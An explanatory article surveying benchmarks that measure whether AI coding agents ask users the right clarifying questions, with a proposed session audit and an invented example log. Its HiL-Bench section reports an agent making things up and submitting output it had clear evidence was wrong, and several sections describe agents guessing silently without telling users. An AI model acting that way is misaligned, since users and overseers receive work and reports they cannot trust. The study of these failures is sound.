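The evidence of benefit is more limited. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* reports that Codex worked for more than seven hours from a single prompt with a plan file similar to the one it publishes. This is one success with nothing to compare it to, and the length of the run doesn't show how good the work was. In the cooking tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, their agent did better than one that always asked, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences. This suggests that recorded preferences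 can replace some questions. However, the tests were designed so that those examples were recent and relevant, and a real project's notes may be neither.

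## Judging whether an agent's questions were needed

To judge whether an agent's questions were needed, a reviewer has to look at what it asked and what it should have asked, because the number of questions can have several explanations. An agent that asked its user ten questions may have asked about decisions that only the user could make, or about facts that were already in the files. An agent that asked none may have had complete instructions, found every answer itself, or guessed without telling the user.

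The number of questions an agent asks can be a misleading guide to whether they were needed. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.5 questions on database tasks and 4.7 on programming tasks. However, 54 percent of its questions on the database tasks concerned a real gap in the task, compared with only 26 percent on the programming tasks.

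### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions on precision and recall, two measures that researchers have long used to judge search engines. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real blocker. Recall is the share of a task's blockers that the agent resolves by asking. An agent with low precision is over-asking, and one with low recall is leaving blockers unresolved, usually because it guesses instead of asking.

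Ask-F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent resolves four of a task's five blockers by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. The harmonic mean of the two is about 14.5 percent, because it stays close to the lower number. An ordinary average would be 44 percent, which is generous for an agent that asked 46 useless questions. The table compares this agent with three others on the same task.

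| Questions asked | Blockers resolved | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 8% | 80% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 4 of 5 | 50% | 80% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 4 of 5 | 100% | 80% | 88.9% |
| 1 | 1 of 5 | 100% | 20% | 33.3% |

If each useful question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to twice the number of blockers resolved, divided by the number of questions plus the number of blockers, which gives 8/55 for the first agent. One more needless question therefore lowers the score as much as one more missed blocker. But a needless question might take the user two minutes, while a missed blocker might ruin a day's work, so Ask-F1 is a poor guide to how much harm an agent's choices did.

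The formula also has a small loophole that lets an agent ask about the same blocker three times without penalty, because precision counts every question about a real blocker as useful.

### How HiL-Bench works

Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI published HiL-Bench in April 2026. It has 300 tasks, half in programming and half in writing database queries. They selected tasks that leading models could usually complete from two existing tests, then had experts add three to five blockers to each. The 1,131 blockers are of three types.

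| Type of blocker | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 476 (42%) | A query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick one is |
| Ambiguous request | 408 (36%) | A query must cover "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently |
| Contradictory information | 247 (22%) | A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California |

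A blocker had to meet seven criteria, and reviewers rejected any that failed one:

1. It could plausibly come up in real work.
2. Without the answer, the result would be wrong or unusable.
3. It has a single correct answer, with exact values or behavior.
4. An agent can't find the answer by guessing or by trying every possibility. This rules out common defaults, such as retrying three times, because an experienced programmer would guess them.
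5. Resolving it doesn't reveal the answer to another blocker.
6. The answer isn't in anything the agent can read.
7. It fits the existing task and isn't a requirement that no reasonable engineer would have thought of.

In theory, the fourth and sixth criteria ensure that every blocker raises a question only the user can answer. Trinh and colleagues also checked this by running models on the tasks. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5 percent of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90 percent of the time when given all the answers.

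A language model plays the human. It compares each question with a list of the task's blockers and returns the exact answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Of the human-labeled questions it accepted, 97 percent were relevant, and it accepted 91 percent of the relevant ones. Agents therefore sometimes got no answer to a relevant question, although the researchers added more phrasings to tasks where this happened often.

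### What HiL-Bench found

Each model had three attempts at every task, and a task counts as solved in the table if at least one attempt succeeded. In the "full information" column, the agent had every answer from the start. In the next column, it had to decide when to ask.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved with the option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
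| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, databases | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
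| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The two GPT models asked only one or two questions per task, and a little over half of those were useful. Someone who dislikes interruptions might have preferred these models, but they solved far fewer database tasks than the other two. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task and resolved many more blockers, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant.

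The drop from full information looks extreme partly because an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an 80 percent chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in 41 percent of attempts, so an agent can ask fairly well and still fail most tasks.

Noticing a gap and asking about it also turned out to be separate skills. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify the failures. In 20 failures on database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up even though it could have asked. In eight of these, it submitted its output despite having clear evidence that the output was wrong.

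### Searching helps agents find the right questions

Trinh and colleagues also ran the database tasks without Claude Opus 4.6's exploration tools. The model could still read the request and ask questions, but it couldn't inspect the database, run queries or look up the business rules. Its recall fell from 61 to 11 percent.

This is some of the best evidence for the search-first rule. Searching mainly showed the agent what to ask, whereas people usually defend the rule by saying that searching replaces questions. An agent can't know that "overall rating" is unclear until it sees that the database has seven rating columns. Recall fell least for contradictions, probably because both conflicting statements were often in the request itself. The test covered one model and one type of task, and its designers placed blockers where an agent would find them only by exploring, so the effect may be smaller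 in ordinary work.

### Training and newer models

Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model also received a final reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. Precision, recall and the number of tasks solved all rose on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa.

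Under these rewards, an agent loses little by asking. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus another 0.25 at the end, so a question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of finding one. A company whose users are hard to reach would probably want a larger penalty.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder led Scale Labs' public ranking, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7. The score column has no label, but it probably shows the share of tasks solved, because the scores of GPT-5.4 and several other older models nearly match their overall shares of tasks solved in the paper. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception, with 24 percent in the paper, so it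 is safer to compare models only within the ranking.

If the score is the share of tasks solved, the leading models must now be resolving most of the blockers, because agents almost never pass these tasks without asking questions. The score doesn't show how many needless questions they asked. Their precision would show this, but the ranking doesn't list it.

An agent's score also depends on the product it runs in. Scale Labs' *HiL-Dynamics* tested the same skill in several coding tools. Better-written instructions raised the share of tasks solved from 7 to 53 percent in Codex, but only from 3 to 15 percent in Claude Code. Instructions that fix one agent's questions may therefore do little to improve another's.

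### Different kinds of needless question

HiL-Bench gives the same reply whether an agent asks about something in the files or about a trivial preference. But these mistakes need different remedies, because the agent should have searched in the first case and made an assumption in the second.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) used more specific labels in *LHAW*. They removed details from tasks in three existing tests to make 285 incomplete versions, then ran agents on these to see whether the missing details mattered. The agents always failed on 121 versions, and their results varied on 94. They reliably worked out what was missing in the other 70, so they had no need to ask.

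A language model judged the agents' questions. It labeled a question redundant if the agent had already asked it or already had the answer, and unnecessary if the request contained the information. It also marked questions that the agent could have answered by exploring. Redundant and unnecessary questions count as over-clarification, as does asking at least three questions for little improvement. Under-clarification includes starting work before asking about something critical.

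| Model | Attempts with over-clarification | Attempts with under-clarification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 31% |

These percentages cover only attempts in which the agent asked something, so they exclude those in which it guessed instead. The models date from 2025, but the labels would work equally well for newer ones.

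Pu and colleagues also divided each model's improvement by the number of questions it asked. On one set of 100 tasks, the option to ask questions raised the share solved by 32 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Claude gained 0.17, so Claude improved as much while asking fewer than half as many questions.

An average like this can hide how little the last questions add. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured how much asking questions improved its average score for partly completed work.

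| What the agent knew about the user | Questions asked | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Busy, and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Waiting in a live session to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The 62 extra questions between the first and second rows added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. Whether those 80 were worth asking depends on the user's time, which the experiment didn't measure.

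*iPrefBench* (2026) applies the distinction between discoverable facts and user-only questions most directly. It tests phone-operating agents on tasks with missing details, some of which are in the user's history and some of which only the user knows. The best agent asked about 44.3 percent of the details that only the user knew, and between 60 and 77 percent of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a separate step for asking questions raised recall and success but lowered precision. On the website tasks of PersonaCUABench, more than half of the agents' questions were about something the user had already said.

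### Whether the agent understood the answer

A good question doesn't help if the agent misunderstands or forgets the reply. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the agent's understanding separately from its finished work. They built 100 programming tasks from jobs on the freelancing website Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000.

An agent first questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses. The researchers then make two copies of the session. In one, the agent builds the software without further help and passes only if the software meets every requirement. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants (512 across all the tasks). Without separate copies, a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" would alert the agent to a rule it had missed.

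| Model | Implementation score | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.0% | 71.8% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39.0% | 73.2% |

GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the tasks without any contact with the client, 49 percent after asking questions, and 75 percent when it had all the requirements from the start. Across the nine models tested, agents stopped asking questions when only about a third to a half of the hidden requirements had been fully explained.

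Agents also built some requirements wrongly even though they described them correctly. This happened with 6 to 8 percent of requirements, depending on the model. Someone who looked only at the finished software might blame these failures on poor questions.

Li and colleagues also let two models keep asking questions while writing the software. GPT-5.6 Luna's implementation score fell from 49 to 26 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 to 13 percent. The researchers suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. The agents may also have started building before they knew enough. These were the two weakest models in the table, so stronger models might do better.

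SWE-Clar instructs the agent to clarify important details and doesn't penalize needless questions, however many it asks. It is a good test of whether an agent learned enough, but it doesn't measure whether the agent wasted the client's time.

### How the user affects the score

*Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ReqClarifyBench, a set of 341 tasks in which an agent must create a whole game, small app or website from a request of about a dozen words. The agent can ask up to 20 questions before writing a requirements document, which the researchers compare with a full version that has an average of 193 separate requirements.

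They measured the share of questions that clarified at least one requirement, which resembles precision. They also scored each document by averaging points across requirements, with 1 for each requirement covered, 0 for each omitted and -1 for each contradicted. Of the six models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest share of clarifying questions, at 19.6 percent, but its documents scored highest, at 0.73. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest share, at 33.4 percent, but its documents scored only 0.36.

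This apparent paradox is probably due in part to when the models stopped asking. Gemini usually stopped after two or three rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol continued for 14 or 15 with users who gave vague answers, and most of those late questions achieved little. Stopping early keeps the share of effective questions high, even if the agent has learned too little. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the best documents when no model could ask anything, so it was better at inferring what users wanted.

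Chen and colleagues used records of real conversations with programming agents to simulate three types of user. On average, 45 percent of the models' questions were effective with an expert who gave detailed answers, 21 percent with a user who kept changing their mind, and 18 percent with a vague user. A manager comparing two agents that work for different people could easily mistake a difference between the users for a difference between the agents.

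The answers did improve the software. When Codex worked from the original short requests, the games scored 0.01, the apps 0.45 and the websites 0.27. When it worked from documents written after questioning, they scored 0.42, 0.94 and 0.66. Some of this improvement came from simply writing requirements down, since documents written without asking anybody led to scores of 0.27, 0.54 and 0.38.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between learning requirements and meeting them across 480 programming projects. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74 percent of the hidden requirements and Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered 70 percent, but Claude's programs passed slightly more tests (38 versus 37 percent). About a fifth of each model's questions matched no hidden requirement.

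### What these tests miss

Most of these tests use simulated users who know the answer. In HiL-Bench, the simulated human has the exact value for every blocker and replies at once. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them. It sent back 561 of 4,418 replies, and 46 percent of those went from wrong to right. Nobody corrects a real client's replies, so an agent in real use also needs to notice when an answer is wrong or when it is asking the wrong person.

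The designers also had to plant the gaps, because calculating recall requires a complete list of blockers. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, so an agent never meets a task where it should ask no questions. An agent trained only on such tasks might learn that something is always missing. The test also leaves out obstacles such as missing permissions, which ImpasseBench covers.

Benchmarks give agents little credit for sound assumptions. HiL-Bench excludes any gap that a sensible programmer could fill with a standard default, so an agent can't show that it knows when a default is good enough. An agent that makes an assumption about a blocker and tells the user gets the same score as one that guesses silently. LHAW does better because 70 of its versions need no question, and SWE-Clar accepts requirements that an agent inferred correctly. But none of the three measures whether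 the agent reported its assumptions in a way that lets the user catch a mistake.

Some tests also discourage grouping questions, even though grouping can spare the user interruptions. In HiL-Bench, a question that covers two blockers gets an answer to at most one. LHAW's judge counts bundled questions as a fault because they can be hard to answer completely. Bundling was the main reason it found quality problems in 97 percent of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked a question.

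### An audit of real sessions

A company can avoid some of these problems by checking a sample of its own agents' sessions. The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method:

1. Choose sessions at random, including ones with no questions, because silent guesses are easy to overlook there.
2. List every question the agent asked and every assumption it made instead of asking. The reviewer has to compare the request with the finished work, since the agent's own report may leave some assumptions out.
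3. For each item, check whether a source the agent was allowed to read held the answer at the time.
4. Work out whether the answer changed the work, or could have.
5. Record what the question cost the user, or what a wrong assumption cost to fix.

For the third step, the reviewer should look at the project as it was when the agent asked. Otherwise a question may look needless only because the agent later saved the user's answer in the files.

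The fourth step is easy to get wrong in hindsight, because a question that could prevent a serious mistake can be worth asking even if the user usually confirms the agent's guess. The reviewer should consider whether another likely answer would have changed the work, and should worry only if the user almost always confirms.

Two people should judge some of the same items separately, since they will often disagree about what a reasonable search would have found. Small samples are unreliable. If 60 of 100 sampled questions are useful, the true share could easily be anywhere from 50 to 70 percent. If the reviewers check every question but only one assumption in ten, they should count each missed blocker as ten when they calculate recall.

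Here is an invented log from the daily sales report, which the agent is still building.

| What the agent did | Did a permitted source have the answer? | What happened | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked which day a late New York sale belongs to | No | The answer changed how the report groups sales | 2 minutes | Right to ask |
| Asked which spreadsheet library the project uses | Yes, the code | Nothing changed | 1 minute | Should have searched |
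| Asked whether it could switch off the old nightly report | No | The user refused because the warehouse relies on it | 2 minutes | Right to ask |
| Asked whether the header row should be gray or blue | No | The user didn't mind | 2 minutes | Should have assumed |
| Asked whether the accounts software can open files over ten megabytes | No | The user didn't know | 3 minutes | Right to ask, but still unresolved |
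| Listed the shops alphabetically and told the user | No | The user kept the order | None | Sound assumption |
| Silently subtracted refunds on the day of the refund | No | The accounts department wanted the day of the sale | 90 minutes | Should have asked |
| Silently converted dollars at the month-end rate | Yes, a project note requires the daily rate | The figures were wrong | 40 minutes | Should have searched |

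Three of the five questions addressed a real blocker, so precision is 60 percent. The four blockers were the business day, the nightly report, the file size and the refunds. The agent resolved two of them by asking, so recall is 50 percent and Ask-F1 is 54.5 percent. A simulated user would have known about the file size, which would have raised recall to 75 percent and Ask-F1 to 66.7 percent. The exchange rate doesn't count as a missed question, because the agent could have found the answer itself.

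The time lost suggests that preventing silent guesses matters more than reducing the number of questions. The five questions took ten minutes of the user's time, and the two needless ones accounted for only three of those minutes. The two silent guesses took up 130 minutes. A manager who saw only the number of questions might tell the agent to ask fewer, which would save three minutes at best and might lead to more silent guesses. It would be more useful to have the agent read the project notes before converting currencies and ask how to treat refunds before calculating any totals.
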